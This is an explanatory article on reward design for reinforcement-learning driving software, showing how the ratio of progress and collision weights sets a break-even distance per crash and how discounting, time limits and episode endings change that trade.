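# How much distance a driving reward trades for a crash, and how to set that trade

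## What a driving reward adds up, and why the ratio of its weights matters

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software acts, receives a score called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect higher rewards. Researchers use it to train driving software, mostly in simulators, where a car can crash thousands of times without hurting anyone. Designers write the formula for the reward, and most formulas add something for progress along the road and subtract a penalty for hitting things. The size of the penalty relative to the reward for progress determines how many kilometres of driving the formula treats as worth one crash. Designers seldom state that figure, but a reader can usually work it out.

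### One short drive

A car has to travel eight blocks to a shop, and its software divides the trip into time steps. At each step, the software takes in the state of the road, chooses an action (some mix of accelerator, brake and steering) and receives a reward. The rule that turns states into actions is called the policy. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, defines a policy more precisely as a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each state.

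An episode is one complete attempt at the trip, and its termination is the event that ends it. Arriving at the shop terminates the episode, and in many simulators a collision does too. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA driving simulator, also lists getting stuck in traffic and driving far above the speed limit as terminations. Designers differ on whether a collision should end the episode. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask (2026) ends a car's run after a collision if the car's collision weight is high enough, reasoning that a real drive ends there too. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), cars carry on after a collision and can collect several penalties in one episode.

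The return is the sum of the rewards over the drive. Suppose the reward is +1 for each block covered and −1 for a crash. A car that reaches the shop has a return of +8. A car that covers four blocks and crashes on the fifth has a return of +3. Traffic is partly a matter of luck, so the same policy will produce different returns on different days, and what the learning algorithm tries to maximise is the expected return, the average over all the drives the policy might produce. If the policy reaches the shop nine times in ten and crashes on the fifth block the tenth time, its expected return is (9 × 8 + 3) ÷ 10, or 7.5. (Many algorithms also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, a number slightly below 1. The sums here leave it out.)

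### The weighted sum

Real driving rewards have more terms than this. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort them into safety, progress, comfort and obedience to traffic rules. The usual recipe multiplies each measured quantity by a fixed weight and adds up the results. With a separate term for time, and traffic rules left aside, it looks like this:

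reward at each step = (w₁ × distance gained) − (w₂ × time elapsed) − (w₃ × collisions) − (w₄ × harsh braking or swerving)

Designers define each term in different ways. Some reward progress once, on arrival, while others reward distance or speed at every step. Some give every collision the same penalty, so that a scrape in a car park counts as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed, while others increase the penalty with impact speed. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) gives a reward of 1 for coming within two metres of the goal. It penalises a collision by 0.1 for every metre per second of speed, plus an amount that the training program draws at random between 0 and 3. It also applies small penalties for harsh acceleration, and a very small penalty for time only while the car is moving or accelerating.

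A single weight in such a formula has no meaning on its own. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* uses 1.0 for reaching the goal, 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road. Multiplying all three by four, to get 4, 3 and 3, makes every drive's return four times what it was, so the ranking of drives doesn't change. The same holds for any positive multiplier, which is why Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, treat a set of weights as a direction and ignore its length, so a reward with four weights involves only three free choices. (Very large or very small numbers can disrupt a learning algorithm in practice, but they do not change which policy is best.) A reported collision penalty of 100 therefore gives no information about safety unless the paper also reports the reward for driving. Abouelazm and colleagues likewise object that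 the meaning of a hand-set collision penalty depends heavily on the size of everything else in the sum.

Unlike multiplying the reward by a positive constant, adding a constant at every step can change which policy is best. Suppose a car is stuck behind an obstacle that will not move. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every time step and 10 for a collision, and the episode ends at a collision or after 200 steps. Waiting gives a total reward of -20, while driving straight into the obstacle gives -10.1, so the best policy is to crash. If we add 0.1 to the reward at every step, waiting gives 0 and crashing gives -10, so the best policy is to wait. The difference in reward between a crashing step and a waiting step is the same in both versions, but the waiting car collects the extra 0.1 for 200 steps and the crashing car collects it for only one.

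If the simulator kept the crashed car in place and continued the per-step penalty until step 200, the penalties would total 30 for crashing and 20 for waiting. Adding a constant to every step's reward could not reverse that order, because both drives would receive it the same number of times. A constant can change the order only when episodes can differ in length, as they do whenever a goal or a crash ends them. De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026) state in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* that subtracting a large enough constant from every reward makes it best to end the episode as fast as possible, and adding a large enough one makes it best to prolong it. The standard illustration, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), is a maze with a reward of −1 per step until the goal. If the reward is +1 instead, the best policy avoids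 the goal forever.

An episode earns zero reward after it ends. Zero is therefore the value of having ended, so a designer cannot shift the zero point of the reward scale arbitrarily.

### A crash that scores better than staying parked

In the 2024 lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, the computer scientist Brad Knox uses that zero to test a reward. One car makes progress for four steps, at +1 each, and then crashes for −1. Another stays parked and collects 0 at every step. Under this reward, the drive that ends in a certain crash has a higher return than staying parked, +3 compared with 0.

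In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) presume that any reasonable group of passengers, neighbours and regulators would rather leave the car parked than have it drive partway and crash. They found that most of the published driving rewards they could check rank the crash higher. The fault is easy to miss because each number looks sensible alone, with a plus sign for progress and a minus sign for crashing.

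A larger crash penalty can put the outcomes in the right order and still favor a policy that crashes often. In another example from Knox's lecture, a successful trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50, which matches the order most people would choose. But the car has to choose a policy, and any policy that involves driving carries some risk of a crash. A policy that succeeds on nine trips in ten and crashes on the tenth has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is still better than staying parked. Five successful trips offset one crash, so driving has the higher expected return until one trip in six ends in a crash. The amount of risk that is acceptable under a reward depends on the differences between the returns, not just their order.

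### Outcomes and hints

Some terms in the sum measure outcomes that people care about for their own sake, such as arriving, the time taken, injuries and damage. Others, called shaping rewards, encourage a style of driving that the designer expects to improve those outcomes, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, leaving a wide gap and not changing lanes. Designers add shaping rewards because arrivals and crashes are rare, and a learner that gets no feedback between them learns slowly.

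Textbooks advise against using the reward to give a car hints about how to drive. Knox and colleagues summarise the advice as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them," because hints can have unintended effects. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving over to give a pedestrian more room. One team that rewarded its cars for staying near the centre of a racing track reported that the cars missed the best line, partly because they kept to the centre.

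Outcome terms can also conflict with each other. A penalty for fuel use discourages accelerating, and sometimes a car must accelerate to avoid a collision. Knox and colleagues argue that if fuel and collisions both matter and are correctly weighted, giving up some of one for the other makes the drive better overall, whereas giving up safety for more lane-centring doesn't improve anything people wanted. They add that a correctly weighted fuel penalty would be far too small to cause many crashes. Their argument is sound, but it depends on the weights being correct.

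To find the outcomes, Shi and Knox suggest listing everything a driver should do and asking why each item matters. Avoiding traffic and avoiding roadworks both matter because they save time. Driving safely and driving smoothly matter because they reduce collisions and discomfort. The designer then needs a way to measure each outcome, which makes outcomes harder to distinguish from hints. For collisions, Shi and Knox propose peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), but an emergency stop that prevents a collision would also register on such a measure.

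Arriving is an outcome, but being halfway there is of little use to a passenger whose car has just crashed, so a reward for each block looks more like a hint about how to arrive. Potential-based shaping, which De Asis and colleagues set out, is a known way to give such hints safely. The designer assigns a score to every state, sets the score of the finished episode to zero, and rewards the car with the change in score at each step. Without discounting, these rewards always add up to minus the starting score over a whole episode, whatever the car does, so they cannot affect which policy is best. If the score is the number of blocks covered, Knox's toy car receives +1 four times and loses all four points at the crash. Its return is then −1, below the parked car's 0. A crashed car keeps ordinary progress rewards, so it can finish with a positive return.

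### Every weighted sum contains a price

The return is the generic reward summed over a whole drive. It equals w₁ times the distance, minus w₂ times the hours, minus w₃ times the number of collisions, minus w₄ times the number of harsh manoeuvres. If two drives are alike except that the second covers more distance and includes one more collision, their returns are equal when the extra distance is w₃ ÷ w₁. For example, if the reward is 1 per kilometre and the penalty is 50 per collision, the extra distance is 50 kilometres. Similarly, w₃ ÷ w₂ is the number of hours that carries the same penalty as one collision, and w₃ ÷ w₄ is the number of harsh manoeuvres that does.

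A reward with weights for both distance and crashes sets a ratio between them, whether or not anyone intended it. Knox and colleagues asked how researchers had arrived at their rewards, and all eight teams that described the process had adjusted weights or terms by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. A team that works this way can set how many kilometres a crash is worth without ever considering what that number should be.

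A reward that adds its terms together without explicit weights still sets a trade between them. Abouelazm and colleagues criticise such rewards for giving safety the same weight as progress, but the relative weight depends on the units. With a collision penalty of 100 and one point per kilometre, a crash is worth 100 kilometres. With one point per metre, it is worth 100 metres. Leaving a term out gives it a weight of zero. If no term measures passenger comfort, a car can lurch any amount to arrive slightly sooner without losing reward.

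### Whether to drive, and how carefully

A crash penalty can be used to answer two questions. One is whether the car should drive at all, which depends on how the expected return of driving compares with the idle baseline, the return for not driving. That baseline is zero for a car that never leaves its parking space, but it can be well below zero for a car that stands still mid-episode while time penalties accumulate. Knox and colleagues point out that people make this choice too when they stay home because of a snowstorm. The answer takes the form of a break-even distance, the number of kilometres per collision at which driving and not driving have the same expected return.

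The other question is how cautiously to drive once the car is on the road and parking is no longer the alternative. On the eight-block trip from earlier, with +1 per block and −1 for a crash, a car that crashes on the fifth block finishes with +3 instead of +8. The crash lowers its total by 5, which is the penalty of 1 plus the reward of 4 for the blocks it didn't complete. This loss is the marginal crash price, and here it is five times the penalty in the formula.

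Suppose the reward also subtracts 0.1 for braking hard, and the car detects something at the kerb of the fifth block that might step out. Braking loses 0.1 for certain, and carrying on loses 5 if there is a collision, so the best policy brakes whenever the chance of a collision is above 2 per cent, which is not reckless. Yet the same reward gives a higher score to a car that sets out and is certain to crash on the fifth block than to one that stays parked.

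## Computing the break-even distance of a reward

Computing the break-even distance of a reward requires only the returns it gives to three drives. In the first, the car reaches its destination. In the second, it drives well until it crashes halfway there. In the third, it idles where it was last parked. Each return is the sum of the drive's rewards, without discounting. Knox and colleagues devised this calculation and published it in their 2021 preprint and the 2023 journal version.

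### Three drives and one equation

Suppose the car can either idle for certain or take a gamble that ends in success with probability p and in the crash with probability 1 − p. When p is close to 1 the gamble has the higher expected return, and when p is close to 0 idling does. Somewhere in between the two are equal. With G standing for the return of a drive, that point is where

G(idle) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

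and solving for p gives

p = (G(idle) − G(crash)) ÷ (G(success) − G(crash))

Knox and colleagues illustrate this with returns of −10 for the crash, −5 for idling and 10 for success. Then p is 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25. Under this reward, driving has a higher expected return than idling as long as the car completes more than one trip for every three crashes.

A probability per trip is awkward to compare between rewards, because a car that completes 96 per cent of its 40-metre trips is a far worse driver than one that completes 96 per cent of its 40-kilometre trips. The next step therefore converts p into distance. At the break-even point the car makes p ÷ (1 − p) successful trips for each crash, and it also covers half a trip on the drive that ends in the crash:

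km per collision = (p ÷ (1 − p) + 0.5) × path length

If the trip in the illustration is 1 km long, the car drives 0.33 km on successful trips and 0.5 km on the crashed one, so the break-even distance is 0.83 km.

The method also works outside driving. It requires one outcome that the software can guarantee, usually by doing nothing, and a gamble between a better outcome and a worse one. Knox and colleagues give the example of a video game in which the player can either finish the level with a single move or go after extra points and risk running out of time.

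### Why a break-even point exists

The equation comes from utility theory, the study of how to represent preferences by numbers. Under its continuity axiom, if someone ranks three outcomes from best to worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good to that person as having the middle one for certain. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, describe this as a "break-even point" and illustrate it by asking at what odds you would swap a banana for a gamble between an apple and a chocolate.

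For a reward, the axiom holds automatically. As p rises from 0 to 1, the gamble's expected return rises steadily from G(crash) to G(success), so if G(idle) lies between them, the expected return equals G(idle) at some value of p. If the crash has a higher return than idling, no such probability exists, and the formula gives a negative p. Only two of the nine rewards that Knox and colleagues could check rank the three drives correctly, so only those two have a break-even distance by this method.

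For people, continuity is an assumption, one of four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used. The others are that a person can compare any two gambles, that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and that mixing the same third outcome into two gambles does not change which is better. Bowling and colleagues explain that preferences satisfy all four exactly when outcomes can be assigned numbers so that gambles are ranked by their expected value. Those numbers are fixed, except that they can all be multiplied by the same positive number or shifted by the same constant. Neither change affects p, which is a ratio of differences between returns, but adding a constant to the reward at every time step can.

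Once p is known, the designer can compare it with the risk that people would accept. One way, described in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025), is to have a person rank several drives and gambles, and then score how closely the reward's ranking agrees, from 1 for full agreement to −1 for a complete reversal. The paper's example compares success, idling, a crash and a gamble that succeeds nine times in ten. The returns are the same as in Knox's lecture, so the reward ranks the gamble above idling. If a person ranks it below idling but agrees about everything else, five of the six pairs match and one does not, so the score is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67. In the paper's study of 11 practitioners choosing rewards for a simple simulated task, access to this score raised the rate at which they picked rewards that produced good policies by 41 per cent.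 However, the score depends on which gambles the person ranks, and it does not measure how far apart the two tolerances for risk are. The break-even distance does, so it is the better tool for crashes, where the acceptable odds may differ from the reward's by a factor of thousands.

### The short form: penalty divided by progress

For a simple reward the whole procedure reduces to one division. Suppose the car earns a steady net reward of r per kilometre, loses P at a crash, and gets zero for idling. On a path of length L, success has a return of rL and a crash halfway has a return of rL/2 − P. The number of successful trips per crash at break-even, p ÷ (1 − p), is the same as (G(idle) − G(crash)) ÷ (G(success) − G(idle)), which here is

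(P − rL/2) ÷ rL = P/(rL) − 0.5

Adding back the half trip cancels the −0.5, and multiplying by L leaves

break-even distance = P ÷ r

The break-even distance does not depend on the path length or on where along the path the crash happens. This is because, over a long period of driving, the total reward is r times the kilometres driven minus P times the number of crashes, which is zero when the kilometres per crash equal P ÷ r.

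In this formula, r is the reward per kilometre after subtracting all routine penalties. For example, suppose a reward gives 1 per metre, subtracts 0.5 per time step at ten steps a second, and subtracts 5,000 for a crash. At 10 metres per second, the car takes 1,000 steps to cover a kilometre, so r is 1,000 − 500 = 500 and the break-even distance is 10 km. At 20 metres per second, it takes 500 steps, so r rises to 750 and the break-even distance falls to 6.7 km, which means the faster car can crash more often per kilometre and still break even.

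Many rewards add a bonus for arriving, and many penalise a car that stands still. With B for the bonus and I for the return from idling, and the crash still halfway, the same algebra gives

break-even distance = L × (P + B/2 + I/2) ÷ (rL + B − I)

When B and I are both zero, this reduces to P ÷ r. When idling has a negative return, the top of the fraction shrinks and the bottom grows, so the reward permits more crashes. The path length no longer cancels.

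### A left turn across two lanes

In *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Isele, Rahimi and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated car to cross junctions without traffic lights. Their reward is +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each 0.2-second time step. An attempt lasts at most 20 seconds.

Knox and colleagues applied their method to a left turn across two lanes. They took the path to be six lane widths of 3.35 metres, or about 20 metres, and assumed that a successful turn lasts 4 seconds. The returns are then:

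- success: 20 steps at −0.01, plus 1, which is 0.8
- idling: 100 steps at −0.01, which is −1
- crash halfway: 10 steps at −0.01, minus 10, which is −10.1

So p = (−1 + 10.1) ÷ (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.8349, which is about 5.06 successful turns per crash. The break-even distance is therefore (5.06 + 0.5) × 0.02 km, or 0.11 km. A car that crashed every 120 metres would have a higher expected return than one that waited at the junction until time ran out.

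### Driving through a crowd

The other reward comes from *LeTS-Drive* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2019), which describes a planner that steers a simulated car among pedestrians. The planner searches through possible futures, guided by neural networks trained to imitate an earlier planner. The reward subtracts 0.1 for each time step and another 0.1 for each action that speeds the car up or slows it down. Reaching the goal adds 0. A collision at speed v subtracts 1000 × (v² + 0.5), with v in metres per second.

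The maps are 40 metres square, so Knox and colleagues took the path to be 40 metres. They used a time step of 0.1 seconds and the planner's averages of 29.6 seconds and 18.2 decelerations per successful trip. A successful trip then has a return of −29.6 − 1.82 = −31.42, and idling until the two-minute limit has a return of −120.

For the crash, both versions of their article print a return of −515.71. That figure cannot be right, because putting it into the equation gives p = 0.817 and a break-even distance of 0.20 km, while the article reports p = 0.9617 and 1.02 km. Half a trip costs 15.71, so the printed figure leaves exactly 500 for the collision, which is the penalty for a car hit at a standstill. Knox and colleagues state that they assumed the car's average speed at impact, 40 ÷ 29.6 = 1.35 metres per second, about walking pace. The penalty at that speed is 1000 × (1.826 + 0.5), or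 2,326, and the return of the crash drive is about −2,342. With that value,

p = (−120 + 2,342) ÷ (−31.42 + 2,342) = 0.9617

which matches the article. The car makes about 25 successful trips per crash, and the break-even distance is (25.1 + 0.5) × 0.04 km, or 1.02 km. The mistake seems to be confined to the printed return, and the published result stands.

Both systems crashed much less often than once per break-even distance. The LeTS-Drive planner collided on 0.2 per cent of its trips, which at 40 metres a trip is one collision in about 20 km. The best network at the left turn collided about once in 10,000 attempts, or once in about 200 km. A break-even distance does not predict how often a trained car will crash, because avoiding another collision still increases the reward even when collisions are already much rarer than one per break-even distance.

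### Idling until when?

In both calculations the idle car loses reward because time passes while it waits, but a car that never leaves the garage loses nothing. If idling is worth 0 instead of −1, the break-even distance of the left-turn reward rises from 0.11 km to about 0.26 km. In experiments where obstacles blocked the car's view, Isele and colleagues extended the time limit to 60 seconds so that the car had time to creep forward. Waiting out that limit has a return of −3, which lowers the break-even distance to about 0.05 km if nothing else changes. The penalty for hitting another car is 10 in all three cases.

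The LeTS-Drive reward is even more sensitive. Every term in it is a penalty, so even a perfect trip has a return of −31.42, and against an idle baseline of zero no safety record is good enough to justify driving. If the idle car instead waits out the two-minute limit, one crash per 1.02 km is good enough. Knox and colleagues point out that this limit does not really end the task, because although the simulation stops at 120 seconds, Cai and colleagues did not use the stopped drives to update the planner's value estimates. Without the limit, a waiting car loses 1 point per second, and after 39 minutes it has a lower return than a car that set off and crashed halfway. The same formula can therefore favour never driving, driving fairly carefully or driving into a certain crash, depending on how long the idle car has to wait.

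Zero is the right baseline for deciding whether to send a vehicle out, while the reward accumulated up to the time limit matters only once the car is on the road. Knox and colleagues describe their idle drive as a car left where it was parked, which suggests a baseline of zero, but for these two rewards they counted what the idle car would accumulate by the time limit. They did use zero for a highway reward in the same survey, because stopping on a highway would be unsafe. They suspect that most time limits exist to make training practical and are not part of the driving problem itself. If so, a break-even distance that depends on the time limit partly reflects a simulator setting.

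In the experiments with blocked views, where the obstacles were 30 metres long, a rule-based driver that crept forward and waited for a safe gap never collided. It got across on 84.1 per cent of attempts, taking 28.6 seconds on average, and ran out of time on the rest. A trained network that could also creep got across on 92.8 per cent of attempts, taking 11.7 seconds on average, and collided on 7.1 per cent. If its collisions came halfway through a typical crossing, the network's expected return is about −0.35, which is higher than the rule-based driver's return of about −0.84 despite the collisions. Both returns are better than the −3 for waiting the full minute, but worse than the return for not making the trip at all.

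### How much the other assumptions matter

Knox and colleagues invited readers to try other assumptions and expected none of them to change the qualitative result. The table below changes one assumption at a time and keeps their idle baselines unless that assumption is the time limit or the penalty per step.

| Reward | Changed assumption | Break-even distance |
|---|---|---|
| Left turn | None | 0.11 km |
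| Left turn | The turn takes 5.4 seconds, the best network's average, instead of 4 | 0.12 km |
| Left turn | The crash comes at the very start, or at the very end | 0.10 km, or 0.12 km |
| Left turn | The path is 40 metres long, with the same journey time | 0.22 km |
| Left turn | No cost per time step | 0.21 km |
| LeTS-Drive | None | 1.02 km |
| LeTS-Drive | The car accelerates as often as it decelerates, and both count | 1.04 km |
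| LeTS-Drive | The path is 30 metres long, with the same journey time | 0.50 km |
| LeTS-Drive | The time limit is one minute | 3.2 km |
| LeTS-Drive | The time cost applies once per 0.3-second planning decision | 3.3 km |

Journey time and the place of the crash hardly change the break-even distance. Path length changes it a good deal, and more so for LeTS-Drive, because a shorter path in the same time means a slower car and so a smaller penalty at impact. The planning row is there because Cai and colleagues gave their planner 0.3 seconds for each decision, while Knox and colleagues counted ten time steps a second.

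Each of these changes moves the result by at most a factor of about three, and human drivers go so much further between crashes that the comparison would have the same outcome. Only the idle baseline departs from what Knox and colleagues expected, because setting it to zero leaves LeTS-Drive with no break-even distance.

### When the penalty grows with speed

For LeTS-Drive, the break-even distance of 1.02 km applies only to crashes at walking pace. With journey time and everything else unchanged, it is 0.20 km for a collision at a standstill, 11.5 km at 5 metres per second and about 45 km at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). It makes sense for the break-even distance to increase with the impact speed, but the distance then means little without that speed.

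The break-even distance depends on the average penalty over the crashes the car actually has, which may differ from the penalty at its average crash speed. If half the collisions happened at a standstill and half at 2.7 metres per second, the mean speed would still be 1.35. But because the penalty depends on the square of the speed, the faster crashes would count for much more, and the break-even distance would be about 1.8 km. A penalty proportional to speed, like the one in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, avoids this problem, but the average must still be taken over speeds at impact, not over the whole drive.

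### What to find out first

The formula for a reward is rarely enough for this calculation. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, only one gave the reward, the discount factor, the rules for ending an episode and the length of a time step in full. They wrote to the researchers behind the other nine for the missing details, and one lead author did not know how much simulated time a step represented. Anyone repeating the calculation needs the following.

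- The length of a time step. Sisask gives a car up to 0.00025 for each step in which it moves at 2.5 metres per second or more. Halving the length of the step would double what the car earns this way per kilometre.
- The car's speed. It determines how many steps a kilometre takes, and for some rewards the speed at impact also determines the size of the collision penalty.
- The path length, or the spacing of any intermediate targets. The reward in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* has a positive term only for reaching the goal, so its value per kilometre depends entirely on how far away the goal is. Sisask also gives 0.25 for each waypoint, and that has no value per kilometre until someone measures the gaps between waypoints.
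- The time limit, and what a stationary car collects until then. If the plan is to compare driving with never setting out, the idle return is zero and the limit drops out.
- Any bonus or penalty at the end of a drive, and whether a collision ends it. A car that can crash, carry on and still collect the bonus for arriving needs a different crash return from the one used here.
- The units. Knox and colleagues confirmed by correspondence that the speed in the LeTS-Drive penalty is in metres per second. Had it been in kilometres per hour, the same formula would have given a break-even distance of 10.9 km.

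## How episode endings, discounting and clipping change the trade

The break-even distance shows when a drive is worth starting. Once the car is on the road, a crash that ends the episode incurs the written penalty and also loses the rewards the car would have earned by continuing, which can be many times larger than the penalty.

### Steady driving as a repeated gamble

Suppose a car drives along an endless road. At each time step it earns r, and with probability h it also crashes, loses P and collects nothing more. The discount factor g makes a reward count g times as much if it comes one step later, g² times as much if it comes two steps later, and so on. Let V be the expected discounted return from driving. One step brings r − hP on average, and with probability 1 − h the car is then in the same position as before, one step later. So

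V = r − hP + g(1 − h)V

and solving for V gives

V = (r − hP) ÷ (1 − g(1 − h))

The denominator is always positive, so V is positive exactly when r is greater than hP. A parked car earns 0, so driving beats parking when the average number of steps between crashes, 1 ÷ h, is greater than P ÷ r. P ÷ r is the break-even distance in steps, and it doesn't depend on the discount factor. With r = 1, P = 50 and one crash per 100 steps, V is 4.6 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 25.1 at 0.99. With one crash per 40 steps, V is negative at both discount factors.

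This holds because the rewards are spread evenly over time. A bonus for reaching the destination is different, since discounting shrinks it more on longer trips. At ten steps a second and a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus two minutes away counts for about six millionths of its undiscounted value, while a crash in the first few seconds keeps most of its value.

### What one more crash costs

If a car that is already driving crashes on this step, it loses P and its return from then on is zero. If it doesn't crash, it starts the next step with an expected return of V, which is worth gV now. The marginal crash price is therefore P + gV. When crashes are rare, V is close to r ÷ (1 − g), and the price is approximately

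P + g × r ÷ (1 − g)

Driving faster might add a little to r and a little to h. It raises the return only if the extra reward per step is greater than the extra crash chance multiplied by this price. (Differentiating V with respect to h gives the same condition.)

*End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) gives a simulated car up to 1 per step for driving at the desired speed and subtracts 1 when the episode ends in a failure such as a collision. Knox and colleagues established that a step lasts 0.1 seconds and that the discount factor is 0.99. The explicit penalty therefore cancels the reward for one step of good driving, which covers 0.8 metres at 30 km/h. Ending the episode also forfeits future reward totalling 0.99 ÷ 0.01 = 99, so at the margin a crash cancels the reward for 100 steps, or 10 seconds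 and 83 metres of driving.

Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 would multiply the break-even distance by ten but raise the total loss from crashing instead of driving on only from 100 to 109. A designer who wanted a more careful car could make that change and see little difference.

The approximation assumes that the car rarely crashes. Under this reward, the marginal loss from a crash is 91 for a car that crashes once every 100 seconds, but only 50 for one that crashes every 10 seconds, because that car would probably have crashed soon anyway. The loss therefore grows as the car improves, even though the reward formula stays the same.

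Some designers rely only on the loss of future reward to discourage crashes. Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated racing car with no collision penalty, because they wanted to discourage crashes without making the car avoid walls and other cars excessively. They describe the lost future reward as an "implicit dynamic lost opportunity cost." With their discount factor of 0.99, a car in steady driving loses about 99 steps of reward when it crashes, however large the reward per step is. But with P at zero, r is always greater than hP, so driving earns more than parking at any crash rate. They then transferred the policy to a one-tenth-scale car and sent another car at it across a junction. In ten trials for each direction of approach, it avoided 60 to 80 per cent of collisions,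 depending on the direction. They did not compare it with a version that had an explicit penalty, so the trials don't show whether leaving the penalty out helped.

The future reward lost in a crash can also be negative. Every term in the LeTS-Drive reward is a penalty, so a crash spares the car the time penalties for the rest of its trip, and the marginal crash price is slightly below the written crash penalty. If the remaining penalties add up to more than the crash penalty, the marginal crash price is negative and the car gets a higher return by crashing, as in the case of the car stuck behind an obstacle.

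### A bonus for surviving

In the formula for V, the chance of surviving a step multiplies the discount factor. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) build a general theory on that product in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. In their theory, each violation of a limit reduces the chance of continuing and so removes part of the future reward, with severe violations removing nearly all of it. They also prove that adding a constant to every step's reward changes the expected discounted return, after rescaling, by that constant times the probability of surviving to a random time. The discount factor sets the distribution of that time.

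A designer can therefore increase the loss from a crash without changing the crash penalty. Adding 1 to every step of the Toromanoff reward would raise the marginal loss per crash from 100 to 199, but it would also make staying stopped more attractive.

### Whether the car learns the price

The marginal crash price describes the best policy under a reward, but a learning algorithm may not find that policy. The desired speed in the Toromanoff reward normally falls to zero as the car approaches a red light or an obstacle, so the car loses no reward by braking. In one experiment, Toromanoff and colleagues fixed the desired speed at its maximum of 40 km/h, so the car could learn to brake only from terminations.

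A stationary car then earned nothing. Stopping for 3 seconds to let a pedestrian cross would have reduced the future reward by about 26 per cent, while hitting the pedestrian would have reduced it to zero, so the best policy still braked whenever a collision was likely. But the trained car hit 58 per cent of the pedestrians it met and ran 69 per cent of red lights. The best cars trained with the adjusted speed hit 15 to 18 per cent of pedestrians and ran fewer than 2 per cent of red lights. The discount factor may be part of the reason, at least for the red lights, because waiting 20 seconds leaves only 13 per cent of the future reward, which made stopping only slightly better than driving through.

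### How far ahead a discount factor reaches

In the 2024 lecture on reward design, Knox recommends calculating how long discounting takes to shrink a reward to 10 per cent of its value. The number of steps is the logarithm of 0.1 divided by the logarithm of the discount factor. The table gives the times for steps of 0.1 seconds, and the marginal crash price when the penalty and the reward per step are both 1.

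| Discount factor | Reward falls to 10% after | Reward falls to 1% after | Marginal crash price | The same at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 seconds | 4.4 seconds | 1 second of driving | 8.3 metres |
| 0.99 | 22.9 seconds | 45.8 seconds | 10 seconds | 83 metres |
| 0.999 | 230 seconds | 460 seconds | 100 seconds | 830 metres |

How quickly a discount factor shrinks the value of future rewards depends on the length of a time step. Two of the systems that Knox and colleagues surveyed used a factor of 0.99, but one, a racing-game driver, took 30 steps a second, and the other, a lane-changing system, took one step every 2 seconds. A reward was discounted to 10 per cent of its value if it was 7.6 seconds away in the game, or 7.6 minutes away in the lane-changing system.

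Discounting also penalises delay, because waiting postpones all the car's later rewards. *MILER* (2026), which describes a driving policy for unstructured terrain, uses a discount factor of 1 "to achieve global optimization and prevent hasty agent behavior." Its car has unlimited time to accumulate rewards, which removes one incentive to take risks.

On an endless road without discounting, V becomes r ÷ h − P, and the marginal crash price becomes r ÷ h, the reward the car earns between one crash and the next. The written penalty P cannot affect which policy is best, because every drive ends in exactly one crash and the penalty therefore lowers every policy's return by the same amount. The best policy earns the most reward per crash, and it would accept twice as many crashes per step for anything more than twice the reward per step. Toromanoff and colleagues trained their car on roads without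 a destination, where every episode ended in failure, so the penalty of 1 affected the best policy only because the algorithm discounted it.

### Two discount factors

Knox distinguishes the discount factor in the problem from the one in the algorithm. The problem's factor is part of the definition of good driving and determines how to score a finished policy. The algorithm's factor makes learning more stable but trains the car on a somewhat different objective. Knox recommends leaving discounting out of any problem whose episodes end, because people don't judge outcomes that way and because discounted returns are hard to interpret. The algorithm can still discount, and in the deep reinforcement learning papers Knox has seen, its factor is never above 0.999 and usually no higher than 0.99.

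The two factors can give very different values for the reward lost in a crash. Suppose the Toromanoff car makes a 1 km trip at 30 km/h, which takes 1,200 steps. Without discounting, a crash halfway loses 601 (600 steps of reward plus the penalty of 1), equivalent to 500 metres of driving. With a factor of 0.99, the loss used in training is about 100, or 83 metres. The undiscounted loss also falls steadily during the trip, from about 1,200 at the start to 1 at the end, when only the penalty is left. A designer who wants late crashes to lose as much reward as early ones has to build that into the penalty.

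Published break-even distances use undiscounted returns, which is right for judging which behavior a reward favors. The algorithm's discount factor matters more for predicting how carefully a trained car will drive.

### When the drive goes on after a crash

If the car continues driving immediately after a collision, it loses no future reward, so each additional crash lowers its total reward by P alone. Driving still beats parking exactly when r is greater than hP. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a simulator where neither a collision nor leaving the road ends the nine-second episode. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* also lets cars continue after a collision, so a car that hits another and still reaches its goal earns 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. If the collision ended the episode, a car that would otherwise have reached its goal would lose 1.75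 by crashing, instead of 0.75.

The difference is larger when the goal is worth more. *SceneFactory* (2026), a driving simulator, gives 45 for reaching the goal and subtracts 6 for a collision. Either event ends the car's run. Ignoring discounting and the smaller terms, a car that was sure to reach the goal loses 51 by crashing, more than eight times the written penalty.

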